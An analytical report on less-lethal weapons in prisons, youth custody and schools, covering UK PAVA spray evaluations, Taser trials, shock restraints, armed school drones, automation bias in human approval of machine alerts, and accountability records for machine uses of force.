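The evaluation couldn't establish that PAVA had any direct effect on violence, which kept rising in both groups of prisons. Its graphs are somewhat more favorable to PAVA than its summary. On a simple average, assaults on staff rose from 36 to 38 per 1,000 prisoners in the prisons with PAVA, and from 53 to 80 in those without. The prison with PAVA did better in all four pairs, which would happen by chance one time in sixteen if the spray made no difference. But most of the gap comes from one comparison prison where the rate doubled, and the evaluators warned that the assault data were incomplete and inaccurate. These figures would have justified a larger trial, but they can't show that PAVA works.

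The findings on reliance were clearer. Officers turned to PAVA sooner than they would have used a baton or their hands, and some called it "C&R in a can", after control and restraint, the prison service's term for holding someone physically. Colleagues and prisoners both said officers relied on it too much. Some officers drew the canister and held it behind their backs, ready to spray, without reporting it, so the true number of uses is unknown. Officers with at least ten years' service used PAVA more than newer ones, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the over-reliance.

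The evaluators expected PAVA to add to the use of batons instead of replacing it, citing an older Home Office trial of CS spray. Police used batons 70 times in the trial areas and 70 times in the comparison areas, but those with CS also sprayed people 726 times. CS evidently served a different purpose from the baton, although it may have replaced some hands-on force.

Reviewers disagreed widely about how many of the 50 uses broke the rules. One member of the project's board thought two did, and another thought 11. Peter Dawson, a former prison governor who directed the Prison Reform Trust, found apparent breaches in 32. His count is easier to discount than the disagreement between the board members, because he opposed the policy and was working from summaries. If people who helped run the pilot couldn't agree on when an officer had "no other reasonable option", a programmer would struggle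 to turn that phrase into a rule for a machine.

The spray also often failed to work as intended. Of the 46 prisoners officers sprayed, 15 had no immediate symptoms, and in five of the 33 incidents the prisoners became more violent. Fifteen of the 46 had mental health problems. In 13 incidents, the spray accidentally affected the officers using it or their colleagues, some of whom had to leave the scene.

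Officers still had a serious case for PAVA. Most staff and many of the prisoners interviewed thought it necessary. Some members of the project's board believed that hands-on restraint was much more likely than PAVA to cause lasting injury, and the evaluation accepted that PAVA had probably prevented some serious harm. Staff felt safer with it, but staff at most of the comparison prisons also felt safer over the same months, which they credited to body-worn cameras and better contact with prisoners.

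### The national rollout

The government announced in October 2018 that every officer in closed men's prisons would get PAVA spray. The largest later study, by Bosworth, Watkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Force*, comes from the prison service. It covers 609 PAVA incidents between April 2019 and April 2023, and officers sprayed someone in 409 of them.

That is 67%, almost the same share as in the pilot and far above the one discharge in thirteen uses for police Tasers. Officers may not record every time they draw the spray without discharging it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a canister is a much weaker threat than a Taser. Whether people surrender at the sight of a police drone may therefore depend on what it carries.

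PAVA has remained rare compared with other kinds of force. In the year to March 2022, officers sprayed it 323 times, under 1% of the techniques they recorded. They gave assaults or fighting as the reason for 84% of PAVA uses, compared with 64% of incidents in the pilot. Practice may have moved closer to the rules, although the reasons are the officers' own accounts. For force of all kinds, officers cited non-compliance slightly more often than assaults (37% against 36%), most commonly because a prisoner wouldn't go into a cell. Staff who could freely use a weapon against non-compliance would therefore have thousands of occasions to use it each year.

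The racial disparity is large. Of the 963 people recorded as sprayed with PAVA, 43% were Black and 35% were white, while Black people made up about 13% of prisoners. More than half of those sprayed were aged 18 to 20. Involvement in fights explains part of the racial disparity. Among men on whom officers used force, assaults were the reason in 37% of cases for Black men and 22% for white men. But when Bosworth and colleagues looked at all types of force together, Black men still experienced more force than their involvement in fights and assaults would predict. They didn't make this comparison for PAVA alone.

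The Prison Reform Trust's *Equality Incapacitated PAVA Briefing* (2023) argues that disproportionate use has become normal and that the prison service isn't meeting its legal duties. Elisabeth Davies, who chairs the national body for volunteer prison monitors, told The Justice Gap that expanding the use of these weapons before addressing the disparity was "wholly irresponsible".

Independent checking is difficult because much of the evidence depends on staff. In the year to March 2022, body-camera footage was available for 51% of uses of force and 46% of those following assaults. Some prisons captured more than 85% and others less than 20%. The low figure for assaults is understandable, because an officer running toward a fight may forget to start recording. A machine could record every use automatically, which would be an improvement if someone outside the prison could see the footage.

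### Spraying children

Officers in young offender institutions, which hold boys aged 15 to 18, had to wait for the national team if they wanted PAVA. According to a ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 24th April 2025* (2025), the team typically took over an hour to deploy, by which time most fights were over. The government therefore let specially trained local staff carry the spray at three institutions, Feltham A, Werrington and Wetherby, starting in August and September 2025.

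*R Howard League v SSJ* (Calver, 2026), the High Court judgment on a challenge to the policy, gives the best account of the reasons for it. Serious assaults in these institutions had risen from 74 to 121 in a year. One attack by five boys left another with critical brain damage. Staff often work in polo shirts, without batons or body armor, and may have to get within reach of someone holding a homemade blade. These dangers make a much stronger case for the policy than a general wish to improve order would.

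Grant Bosworth, a prison service researcher, advised in 2023 that PAVA could stop serious incidents when staff were outnumbered but was "unlikely to reduce overall violence". He expected disproportionate use to be the biggest lasting problem. A consultant pediatrician found very little research on PAVA's medical effects on children, and warned that staff might hesitate to give first aid if they risked being exposed to PAVA themselves.

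The court rejected the challenge in January 2026. The Justice Gap's *Decision on PAVA spray use against children* (2026) called the ruling "finely balanced". The judge decided that the government had acted lawfully, which does not establish that the policy was wise or that the spray reduced harm.

How often staff have used PAVA depends on what one counts. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Alison Clarke, Executive Director of the Youth Custody Service* (2026) summarizes official figures for August 2025 to March 2026, in which staff drew PAVA 20 times and sprayed it 12 times across eight incidents. The Howard League's figure of 33 children and young people by March is compatible with these if one spray often hits several people in a fight, but counting 33 people makes PAVA seem much less like a last resort than counting eight incidents does.

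Hyphen's *Pepper spray used on 10% of teens at young offender institutions* (2026) reports that staff at Feltham and Werrington had sprayed 18 young people by November 2025, out of 174 held there. The 174 comes from inspections on particular days, and more boys than that will have passed through in the period, so the true share is below 10%. That is still high for a weapon the government had said would be used extremely rarely.

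In August 2026 the government extended the policy for a year. In *Extension of the use of PAVA (incapacitant spray)*, the justice minister Richards (2026) told a parliamentary committee that reviewers had found one unjustified use and some minor breaches, and that managers had retrained staff and, where necessary, withdrawn permission to carry the spray. Officials will now monitor effects on health and behavior. The Youth Justice Board's *YJB response to the PAVA rollout extension* (2026) opposed the extension, citing a lack of evidence that PAVA reduces violence or makes custody safer. The board's view deserves some weight because it is a public body that advises ministers on youth justice.

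### Tasers behind bars

England and Wales began a trial of Tasers in men's prisons in July 2025. BBC's *Taser trial for prison officers to tackle violence* reported that the Prison Officers' Association considered Tasers long overdue, and that the authorities had paid assaulted staff and prisoners more than £20 million over five years. The union also wanted the government to deal with the causes of the violence, according to the Morning Star. The Prison Reform Trust argued similarly in *PRT comment* (2025), accepting that Tasers might help restore order in extreme situations but not that they addressed overcrowding, idleness or poor mental health.

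In the prison trial, only 20 specialists had access to Tasers, for incidents such as hostage-taking and barricades. Prisoners' Advice Service's *Tasers ultimately never fired during first nine months of prison trial*, which summarizes a BBC report, says that officers had deployed Tasers five times by April 2026 but had never fired them. At two prisons, they aimed the Taser's red dot at someone as a warning.

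The absence of shots is encouraging, but five uses are too few to show much. At the street rate of one discharge in thirteen uses, five uses would pass without a shot about two thirds of the time. The government has said it will issue Tasers to 500 officers, and the president of the Prison Governors' Association expects that some prisons will eventually have staff who carry them routinely. Those officers would face ordinary refusals and scuffles, which the specialists don't. PAVA also went first to a national team and later to every officer in closed men's prisons, and the team's record didn't predict how wing staff would use it.

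New Zealand's police, by contrast, decided in 2020 to stop using Tasers in custody areas. There is a good argument for restricting Tasers more tightly in a police cell than on the street. Officers have usually searched the person already, they have colleagues nearby, and they can lock the door. An exception might still make sense if a detainee were attacking a cellmate with a blade.

Court cases from the United States show how minor the dispute that leads to force can be. In *Kingsley v. Hendrickson*, a Wisconsin jail detainee refused to take down a piece of paper covering the light in his cell. Officers handcuffed him, moved him to another cell and used a Taser on his back for about five seconds while he was still in handcuffs. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that people awaiting trial need only show that the force was objectively unreasonable, not that the officers meant to punish them.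 Convicted prisoners generally face a harder test that depends on the officer's intent.

In *Thomas v. Bryant* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld an order restricting the use of irritants in a Florida prison. Officers had sprayed prisoners for creating disturbances in their cells. Some of these prisoners were too mentally ill to understand or obey orders, and the court found that spraying them when there was no emergency was cruel and unusual punishment. A federal judge in California reached a similar conclusion in 2014 after watching videos of officers spraying mentally ill prisoners in their cells. Both examples come from cases that reached a judge, so they don't show how common the practice is.

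### Belts, cuffs and remote control

For decades, some custody officers have been able to apply force remotely. A shock belt holds a battery and electrodes against the wearer's body, and a shock cuff does the same on an arm or leg. An officer can trigger either device from a distance by pressing a button on a transmitter, which delivers a painful shock that typically lasts several seconds. American courts and prisons have used these devices during trials and transfers, mainly to prevent escapes and attacks.

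Officials have used body-worn shock devices on people who weren't being violent. In 1998 a judge in Long Beach, California, ordered a deputy to activate a stun belt on Ronnie Hawkins, who was defending himself in court and kept interrupting. In 2014 a Maryland judge, Robert Nalley, had a deputy shock Delvon King through an ankle cuff because King wouldn't stop talking. Nalley later pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offense. Both judges used a security device to silence someone in open court, in front of witnesses, and people in a prison corridor have much less protection than that.

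A shock belt also differs from a Taser on an officer's hip because the wearer is under threat the whole time. The operator doesn't need to aim, and pressing the button by accident delivers the same shock as pressing it deliberately.

Some designs also remove the button. In a US patent application published in 2012, Scottsdale Inventions described restraints that could shock a detainee automatically, for example when a sensor detected that they had left a permitted area. The application doesn't show that anyone built or sold the restraints, but California's prisons have had lethal electrified fences since 1993. Nobody decides to use the fence on a particular person, and it can't distinguish an escaping prisoner from a confused one. The first of these fences also killed birds, so the state had to add netting.

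In 2023, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies, proposed that governments ban the manufacture, trade and use of body-worn shock devices as part of a wider treaty on equipment used for torture. *Use of Force Briefing 2025* (2025) says that successive rapporteurs have called for a blanket ban on direct-contact shocks, including those from a Taser pressed against someone. The rapporteurs accept that firing a Taser from a distance can be compatible with human rights if the target is armed or violent.

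That distinction makes sense for officers, because a contact shock causes pain without incapacitating the person, who is usually already within reach. It is less useful for machines because, like North Dakota's drone law, it doesn't cover who decides to fire.

### Robots in prisons

South Korea tested unarmed patrol robots at a prison in Pohang in 2012. The robots had cameras, microphones and software meant to detect violence or suicidal behavior, and officers could talk to prisoners through them.

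In 2010, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department announced a more aggressive plan to install a device in a jail that heats the skin painfully with a beam of millimeter waves. An officer would have used a joystick to aim it at prisoners who were fighting. The plan stalled after civil liberties groups objected. It is unclear whether any prison has an armed robot or drone as of late 2026, but a prison that wanted one could start with a camera robot and a canister of PAVA.

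The best argument for using such machines in custody comes from young offender institutions. If five boys are stamping on another and the nearest officer is alone, a remote operator could trigger a sprayer on the ceiling within seconds. The spray would probably hit the victim too, and the operator couldn't rinse anyone's eyes or check their breathing. Using it might still be justified if the alternative were brain damage. But that argument covers only a rare emergency with a person watching, and prison managers would soon be tempted to use the same equipment for routine control.

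### A machine that guards a line

Suppose a prison paints a line across a cell-block corridor and installs an autonomous machine beside it. When someone crosses the line during lock-up, the machine plays a warning in English and, five seconds later, sprays PAVA. Its sensors detect every crossing.

A machine programmed to spray anyone who crosses a line would still break the rules that applied to officers in the pilot. Officers could use the spray only when there was a threat of serious harm and no other reasonable option, and crossing a line does not show either. They also had to use it reactively. The machine's use of force is arguably planned each time because it was programmed in advance, even though nobody knows who the next person to cross will be.

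To meet those rules, the machine would have to work out why the person crossed.

| Why the person crosses | What the camera may show | What an officer could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To attack someone | A man running with his arms raised | Restrain him, or spray him if nothing else would prevent serious harm |
| To escape an attack | A man running with his arms raised | Let him through and protect him |
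| He is deaf or doesn't understand English | A man who ignores the warning | Step into view and gesture |
| He has low blood sugar or has just had a seizure | A man who staggers and doesn't answer | Call a nurse |
| He is psychotic and thinks the voice is a hallucination | A man who shouts and keeps walking | Keep back and call mental health staff |
| He refuses to go to his cell | A man who stands still past the line | Talk to him or wait |

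Using the spray could be justified only against the first person, and on camera he may look exactly like the second. Better software might tell them apart by following the whole incident, including who was chasing whom. But deafness and many illnesses have no reliable visible signs, and a longer warning doesn't help someone who can't hear it.

Connecting the machine to prison records wouldn't solve this either. Bosworth and colleagues found that prisoners' case notes mentioned disabilities, learning difficulties and neurodiversity that were missing from the main database. In the PAVA data, staff recorded disability as "not known" for 14% of people. If the machine treated a blank field as "no disability", it would spray people whose condition staff had already written down elsewhere. Even a perfect record would miss a man who arrived yesterday or had a head injury an hour ago.

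A sensible minimum would be for the machine to respond to silence or failure to comply by calling an officer, never by using force. It could use spray only if the officer saw a threat of serious harm, considered whether the person could understand and obey, and approved. This slows the response, but most people who cross the line aren't about to hurt anyone, so little is lost by waiting.

Unlike police on a street, the prison can also put a locked gate across the same corridor. The gate would stop, without hurting them, the deaf man, the ill man and the man refusing to go to his cell. Staff would need to open it quickly for a fire or for someone fleeing an attack, but that is a much easier problem than teaching a machine to tell these people apart.

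## Deciding who authorizes each use and who answers for it

If an officer must approve each spraying in that prison corridor, an investigator can later ask the officer why. The answer may not establish who was responsible, because the officer may have decided in three seconds, from a blurred picture and an alert from software that another company wrote. Responsibility is even harder to assign with school drones, because a private pilot in one state may use force on a student in another.

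Suppose weapon-detection software on a hallway camera at a Florida high school flags a 15-year-old boy's black tripod as a rifle. A teacher glimpses the boy carrying it and presses a panic button. A pilot in Austin, Texas, flies a drone to the boy and orders him to drop the gun. He runs. A supervisor approves pepper gel, and the pilot sprays the boy, then rams him with the drone. The boy loses the sight in one eye. This incident is invented, but Mithril Defense does fly its school drones from Austin.

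| Who | What they decided | What they knew | How US law might reach them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | How fast the drone can hit someone, and which strikes its software blocks | That a full-speed strike causes significant injury | Product liability, negligence |
| Software developer | How gun-like an object must look to trigger an alert | How often the software mistakes other objects for guns | Product liability, if a court treats software as a product |
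| Buying agencies | Which schools get drones, and on what terms | That nobody had used the drones in a real attack | A civil rights claim against the school district over its own policies; negligence, with a cap on damages |
| Supervisor | To allow the pepper gel | What the pilot reported, and perhaps the live video | An excessive force claim, though a public officer may have immunity |
| Pilot | To order, spray and ram | What the drone's camera showed for a few seconds | Battery, negligence, perhaps excessive force or a criminal charge |
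| Teacher | To press the button | A glimpse of a long dark object | Very little, unless the teacher knew the alarm was false |

When Mithril began selling its drone service, its chief executive, Justin Marston, was still working out with lawyers when pilots would use the weapons and who would take responsibility, according to Magill (2025) in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools*. Campus Guardian Angel's *Master Security Services Agreement* (2025), an unsigned draft contract between Mithril and the Boerne school district in Texas, lets the company's operators check the alarm, launch the drones if they think it appropriate, and use force in "emergency circumstances (or perceived emergency circumstances)". The Florida schools may have different terms.

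### Suing the pilot or the officer

Americans usually bring excessive force claims under a federal civil rights law, Section 1983, which applies only to people acting for a state or local government. The pilot is a private employee, but courts sometimes treat contractors as government actors when they do a public job such as guarding prisoners. A court might treat the pilot as one too, particularly if a sworn officer gave the order. If it did, it would ask whether the force was objectively reasonable. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider the whole encounter and not only the moment of threat, so the boy's lawyers could also criticize the decision to launch before anyone had checked the alarm.

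Under qualified immunity, public officials don't owe damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established, and courts often want an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who was sitting with his arms raised when police released a dog on him. An earlier ruling had barred police from releasing a dog on someone lying down, but the court decided that this didn't clearly establish the rule for someone sitting. There is apparently no ruling on ramming a student with a drone, so qualified immunity could protect an officer who authorized it even if the force was excessive.

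The pilot might not get the same protection. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), the Supreme Court refused qualified immunity to guards at a private prison, partly because they worked for a for-profit company with little government supervision. The Campus Guardian Angel draft describes a similar arrangement, with all staff under the company's "direction and control". But the court left open whether contractors under close official supervision qualify. Press accounts differ on whether a sworn officer must authorize force by Mithril's pilots. An officer's approval is a useful safeguard, but it could make it harder for the boy to recover damages.

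He could also sue the pilot for battery or negligence under state law, where this federal immunity doesn't apply. But Florida has its own immunity for people who reasonably believe force is necessary to protect others, even if they are wrong. The case would then depend on whether a reasonable pilot would have mistaken the tripod for a rifle.

Operating a drone from another state complicates a criminal case more than a civil one. A company that flies drones inside a Florida school can generally be sued in a Florida court, usually under Florida law, wherever its pilot sits. Florida can also charge a pilot in Texas with a crime for an act that causes harm in Florida, but it may not be able to have the pilot extradited. The Constitution requires a governor to hand over a suspect only if the suspect fled the state where the crime occurred, and the pilot was never in Florida. The extradition law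 that most states have adopted allows a governor to hand over such a suspect but doesn't require it, and it covers only acts that intentionally resulted in a crime.

Licensing is also unresolved. Marston told Magill that rules on licensing private guards affected who could take responsibility for using the weapons, and the Boerne draft lists the company's Texas license as "Pending". A school in another state should find out whether the pilots need a license from that state.

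### Suing the manufacturer, the developer or the school

Product liability law lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over an unreasonably dangerous design or an inadequate warning. What the manufacturer knew often matters. Campus Safety's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention* quotes Marston telling Texas senators that a drone strike at 60 to 70 miles an hour is "less lethal, but it will cause significant injury". The boy's lawyers would ask why the software let the drone hit someone in the face at that speed. Mithril could reply that a slower drone wouldn't stop a gunman. The lawyers might then propose a lockout that allows full speed only after the pilot confirms seeing someone shoot. Isaacs and colleagues think a vendor should be liable for leaving out such a lockout if the vendor should have foreseen the injuries.

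They would mostly hold police responsible when a robot works as designed but police misuse it, and the vendor when it malfunctions. If a robot completes a proper task in an unexpectedly harmful way, such as injuring bystanders while catching a robber, they suggest that both might be liable. They also argue that greater autonomy should increase the operator's liability, whereas with self-driving cars it usually shifts blame to the manufacturer. They want police to have an incentive to keep supervising the robot. Mithril both makes the drones and employs the pilots, so it can't blame someone else's pilot, but it can still blame the camera software, the teacher or the school.

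The developer would say that its software only sent an alert and that people decided what to do. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead. Some scholars whom Isaacs and colleagues cite would let courts use the robot's data to infer a fault from the accident itself, and the vendor would then have to rebut that inference. This would help a bystander whom a drone hit by accident, but not the boy with the tripod, because the pilot meant to hit him.

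The buyers made their decisions months earlier. The Florida Senate's *Campus Guardian Angel Program* (2025), a funding request, leaves the choice of schools to the state's Department of Education and describes the drones as "designed to stop school shooters immediately", though no school had used them against a shooter. People generally can't sue a state agency for damages under Section 1983. They can sue a school district, but only over its own policies or customs, not just because someone it hired did wrong. A written policy that let pilots ram people before checking an alarm would be an obvious basis for a suit, and a district can't claim qualified immunity. Yona also raises the possibility that someone wounded in a school without drones might sue the district for not having them.

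The boy's family would also need a defendant who can pay. The Boerne draft requires $1 million of liability insurance per incident, but the drafter added a note after the requirement that reads "need to sort through insurance". The school and the company each promise to cover outsiders' claims that result "solely and directly" from their own negligence or willful misconduct. Several people contributed to the boy's injury, so each side could argue that it wasn't solely at fault. The draft also gives outsiders no rights under the contract, so the boy could still sue for negligence but couldn't enforce the company's promise to take all necessary precautions for students' safety.

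Isaacs and colleagues propose a fund that would compensate people harmed by police robots without requiring them to sue the police. They model it on the US program for vaccine injuries. Vendors and buyers would pay for it through a tax on each product, and regulators would set a higher tax for robots with weaker safeguards or more past claims. A school drone operator could reasonably pay into the same fund.

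### The same injury in England and Wales

In England and Wales, a private company would need the government's permission to put these drones in a school, because pepper spray and Tasers are prohibited weapons under the Firearms Act 1968.

If police flew the drone, the boy could sue the chief constable, who is legally responsible for officers' wrongful acts on duty. There is no qualified immunity, so he wouldn't need to find an earlier case with similar facts. He might still lose if the officer's mistake was reasonable. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), a case over the fatal shooting of an unarmed man in a raid, the House of Lords held that an officer who mistakenly believes he is under threat has a defense to a civil claim only if the mistake was reasonable. Police must also refer serious injuries to an independent watchdog, even if nobody complains.

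A claim against the manufacturer would be more like an American one. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but the law is unsettled on whether software sold on its own counts as a product.

### When approval is a real decision

The pilot is the easiest person to blame because they pressed the last button. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that people with limited control over an automated system often take the blame for its failures, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If someone had no practical way to refuse a use of force, blaming them for approving it would be unfair, and their approval wouldn't have protected anyone.

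Campus Safety reports that Marston's goals include responding within five seconds. If the drone then reaches the suspect 15 seconds after the alarm, the pilot has about ten seconds to fly it and check the threat. A school can relieve this pressure by separating the decision to launch from the decision to use force. The drone can launch at once, while the pilot holds back any force until someone has checked the alarm or the pilot sees a person shooting. In a real attack, waiting could lead to more deaths if the pilot's view is poor, but without the wait the check may never happen.

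The approver needs live video and the seconds before the alert, not just the image the software misread. Other people's knowledge helps too. Blad reports that Mithril's team can talk directly to the teacher who pressed the button. In the tripod case, asking "Did you see him point it at anyone?" might have been enough.

An operator should be able to refuse a use of force as quickly as approve it, without having to justify the refusal to a supervisor during the encounter. A supervisor who can only permit force is less dangerous than one who can order it. Isaacs and colleagues suggest locking the weapon until a supervisor approves the use and certifies that it complies with the rules. They also note that sharing a decision could make each person feel less responsible, although it could let calmer judgment prevail.

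An operator who sees "rifle, 91%" on a screen may think there is a 91% chance of a rifle. The screen would be more useful if it showed how many of the last 100 alerts at that school were real, which will usually be none. The operator should also know which objects, possibly including tripods, the software most often gets wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice, either by following it when it is wrong or by missing something because the computer gave no warning. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and everyone had gauges that were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those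 without it. When it wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed it was wrong.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time and very experienced radiologists 82%. When it was wrong, those rates fell to about 20% and about 46%.

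The experiment closest to operating an armed drone is reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall how one of the images had been marked and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. The images were deliberately hard to remember and nobody was in danger, so the size of the effect may differ in real operations. But a pilot with an unclear picture and a few seconds to decide is also likely to be unsure, and so may be easy to sway.

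Adding a second person doesn't reliably help catch a computer's mistakes. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were as likely as individuals to follow a wrong instruction or miss an event that the computer hadn't flagged. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no better at noticing what the computer missed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer of these errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. This suggests that reviewing approvals could improve them as well as help assign blame later.

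None of these experiments tested whether people approve force more readily when they think of the weapon as "non-lethal", though it seems likely, because a mistake would appear less serious. A department can test its own operators by including false alerts in training without telling them which ones are false. If an operator approves 20 of 50 false alerts, human approval is stopping only 60% of the software's mistakes. A log showing that an operator approved every alert in actual use is much less informative, because the software may have been right each time.

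### The turret in Hebron

In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remotely controlled turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron. VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* describes the turret as a launcher for stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped rounds, installed as part of a pilot program for dispersing crowds. The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* quotes Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist from the city, who said that hundreds of people pass the site and that "any failure of this technology could impact many people."

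A soldier and software share control of the turret. According to its maker, as reported by the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, the turret tracks a target only after a human decision, and the AI doesn't choose whom to shoot. On that account, the soldier is responsible for choosing the person, and the software keeps the aim on them.

But someone could get hurt without either side accepting the blame. Suppose the soldier selects a man throwing stones, a boy runs in front of him, and the tracking software switches to the boy. The company could say the soldier should have noticed, and the soldier could say the screen still showed a locked target. An investigator would need a recording that marks the person the soldier selected, the person the software was tracking at each moment and the person the round hit. The soldier would also need a way to cancel the shot until the last instant.

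The maker also said the weapon should not hit bystanders. Accurate tracking might achieve that with a sponge round. But tear gas affects everyone nearby, however well the launcher is aimed, so a soldier using it has to judge the whole street rather than one target.

Omar Shakir of Human Rights Watch objected that such technology removes the human judgment that policing requires. Whether he is right about this turret depends on how long soldiers have to decide, what they can see and how often they refuse a shot, and the public statements don't cover these. The army replied to concerns about such weapons partly by noting that the system doesn't use live ammunition, which affects how badly someone might be hurt but not who chooses the target.

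The turret was apparently still at the checkpoint in 2024, since a photograph from that year in Global Voices' *Israel is using surveillance technology to subjugate and target Palestinians* (2024) shows the Smart Shooter system there. It is unclear whether the turret remains in late 2026, whether the pilot program has ended or how often soldiers have fired it. A Palestinian injured by it would find it hard to win compensation, because Israeli law exempts the state from liability for acts of war and defines them broadly.

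### Less-lethal, so less reviewed

Calling a weapon less-lethal can reduce outside scrutiny before anyone fires it. US law forbids arming a drone with a "dangerous weapon", which Magill defines as something used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious bodily injury. Marston considers pepper spray and flash-bangs permissible under this definition. The argument is weaker for a drone that rams people, given his testimony about significant injury. But the Federal Aviation Administration doesn't regulate flights inside buildings, so it probably won't decide the question for school hallways.

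Once a weapon is in use, the "less-lethal" label affects which incidents get investigated. Ba and Grogger describe how this worked in Chicago, where a supervisor had to approve an officer's force report and notify the city's outside oversight agency of every Taser discharge. The agency was supposed to investigate them all but lacked the resources. From 2009, it investigated Taser incidents only if they involved serious injury or death, a person under 18, or a person aged 65 or older. The next year, the police department more than doubled its stock of Tasers.

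The severity of an injury depends partly on luck and is a poor guide to whether the officer should have used force, although an agency with too few investigators has good reason to start with the worst injuries. In Sierra-Arévalo's interviews, a sergeant considered it excessive force when an officer fired a Taser at the distressed man whose coat stopped the darts. Under Chicago's rule, the agency would have investigated if the same shots had knocked the man down and cracked his skull. Since the coat stopped the darts, it wouldn't have investigated unless he was seriously hurt in some other way or fell into one of the rule's age groups.

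Selective review may also encourage more use. In Ba and Grogger's model, Tasers appeal to officers partly because people are less likely to call their use excessive force, which lowers the officer's risk of punishment. If officers learn that nobody outside the department examines most discharges, that risk falls further. Ba and Grogger's data don't test this effect separately.

Investigating a random sample of incidents would fix much of the problem with modest extra work. Suppose an agency investigates every serious injury and a random one in ten of the other incidents. If an operator wrongly uses force 20 times a year without seriously hurting anyone, there is an 88% chance that the agency will investigate at least one of those uses (1 − 0.9²⁰). With five wrongful uses, the chance is 41%. A department with only one or two armed machines should have few enough uses of force to review them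 all. Isaacs and colleagues recommend independent, public reviews of every use of force by a police robot.

### Why complaints are a poor gauge

Departments often cite a low number of complaints as evidence that officers use a weapon properly. In the City of London trial, officers used more force on shifts with a Taser, yet the public made fewer complaints about those shifts. The difference in complaints could easily be due to chance, and even if it were real, it wouldn't show that people had been treated better.

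The number of complaints depends on how often officers use force and what share of the people affected complain. If officers use force 100 times and one person in ten complains, there are ten complaints. If they use it 123 times but only one in 20 complains, there are about six. People may not complain because they are ill, were drunk, fear the police, don't know they can complain, or face a criminal charge and want to avoid making a statement. A department that makes complaining easier may receive more complaints even as its conduct improves.

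Someone hurt by a machine may also not know whom to complain about, because a drone doesn't display its pilot's name and the pilot may be a thousand miles away. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a mother in the Atlanta area who learned from local television that the state had approached her child's school about hosting Mithril's drones. If parents can be unaware that the drones have arrived, some will also not know which company to complain to after an injury.

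Each complaint is worth investigating because it may reveal a case that the records miss, but complaints can't show how often such cases happen.

The company's count of false alarms could be incomplete too. In the Campus Guardian Angel draft, a "False Alarm" is an alarm that a person raises with a panic button or the app. If the camera software mistakes a tripod for a rifle and nobody presses anything, the mistake doesn't count. The draft also leaves a blank for the number of false alarms that would require compensation. If the school would have to pay, teachers might hesitate to press the button in a real attack.

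### A record of one machine use of force

Police already keep detailed records of how they use some weapons. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Incapacitating Weapons* quotes an officer whose department accounts for every cycle of a Taser. The center's model policy for officers calls for a warning with time to comply, systematic records of Taser use, medical attention afterward and a preliminary report within five days. A machine can record much of this information automatically. The table shows what a record of the invented tripod case might contain.

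| Entry | Example | What an investigator could establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor data | Video and sound from 30 seconds before the alert until police arrive, with the drone's position and speed | What the pilot could see, and whether the boy had started to comply |
| Alert | 10:14:02, hallway camera: "rifle, 91%", with the original frames; 10:14:05, panic button | Whether software or a person started the response, and whether the teacher was reacting to the software |
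| Warnings given | 10:14:20, in English: "Drop the gun and lie down"; spray at 10:14:25 | How long he had to respond, and whether he could hear, understand and obey |
| Who approved | Names, employers and licenses of the pilot and supervisor; what each had on screen; the force each approved | Who had the authority to use force, and whether the supervisor saw anything the pilot didn't |
| Time to approve | Pilot's request at 10:14:22; supervisor's approval at 10:14:24 | Whether two seconds allowed a real check, and whether this supervisor always approves that fast |
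| Discharges | One burst of gel from 2 meters; one strike to the face at 52 miles per hour | Whether each use of force matched what the supervisor approved |
| Injury | Loss of sight in the left eye; doctor's report and a follow-up after 30 days | How serious the harm was, and whether the gel or the strike caused it |
| Aid given | Nurse called at 10:14:40; reached him at 10:17:10 | Whether a delay made the injury worse, and who was responsible for it |
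| Software version | Versions of the detection and flight software, the alert threshold and the date of the last change | Whether the fault was already known, and whether the same version makes the same mistake when rerun on the video |

In this case the record would show that the supervisor approved only the gel, two seconds after the request, and that the pilot rammed the boy without further approval. It would also show that the boy had only five seconds to drop a gun he didn't have. A report that "the operator used less-lethal force after a warning" would be accurate but would omit these facts.

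The operator should record each time the machine threatens someone without firing and each time a person refuses an alert. Without records of refusals, nobody can tell how often requiring approval prevents a mistake. The clocks on the camera, the drone and in the control room must also agree, since a three-second error could reverse the recorded order of a warning and a shot.

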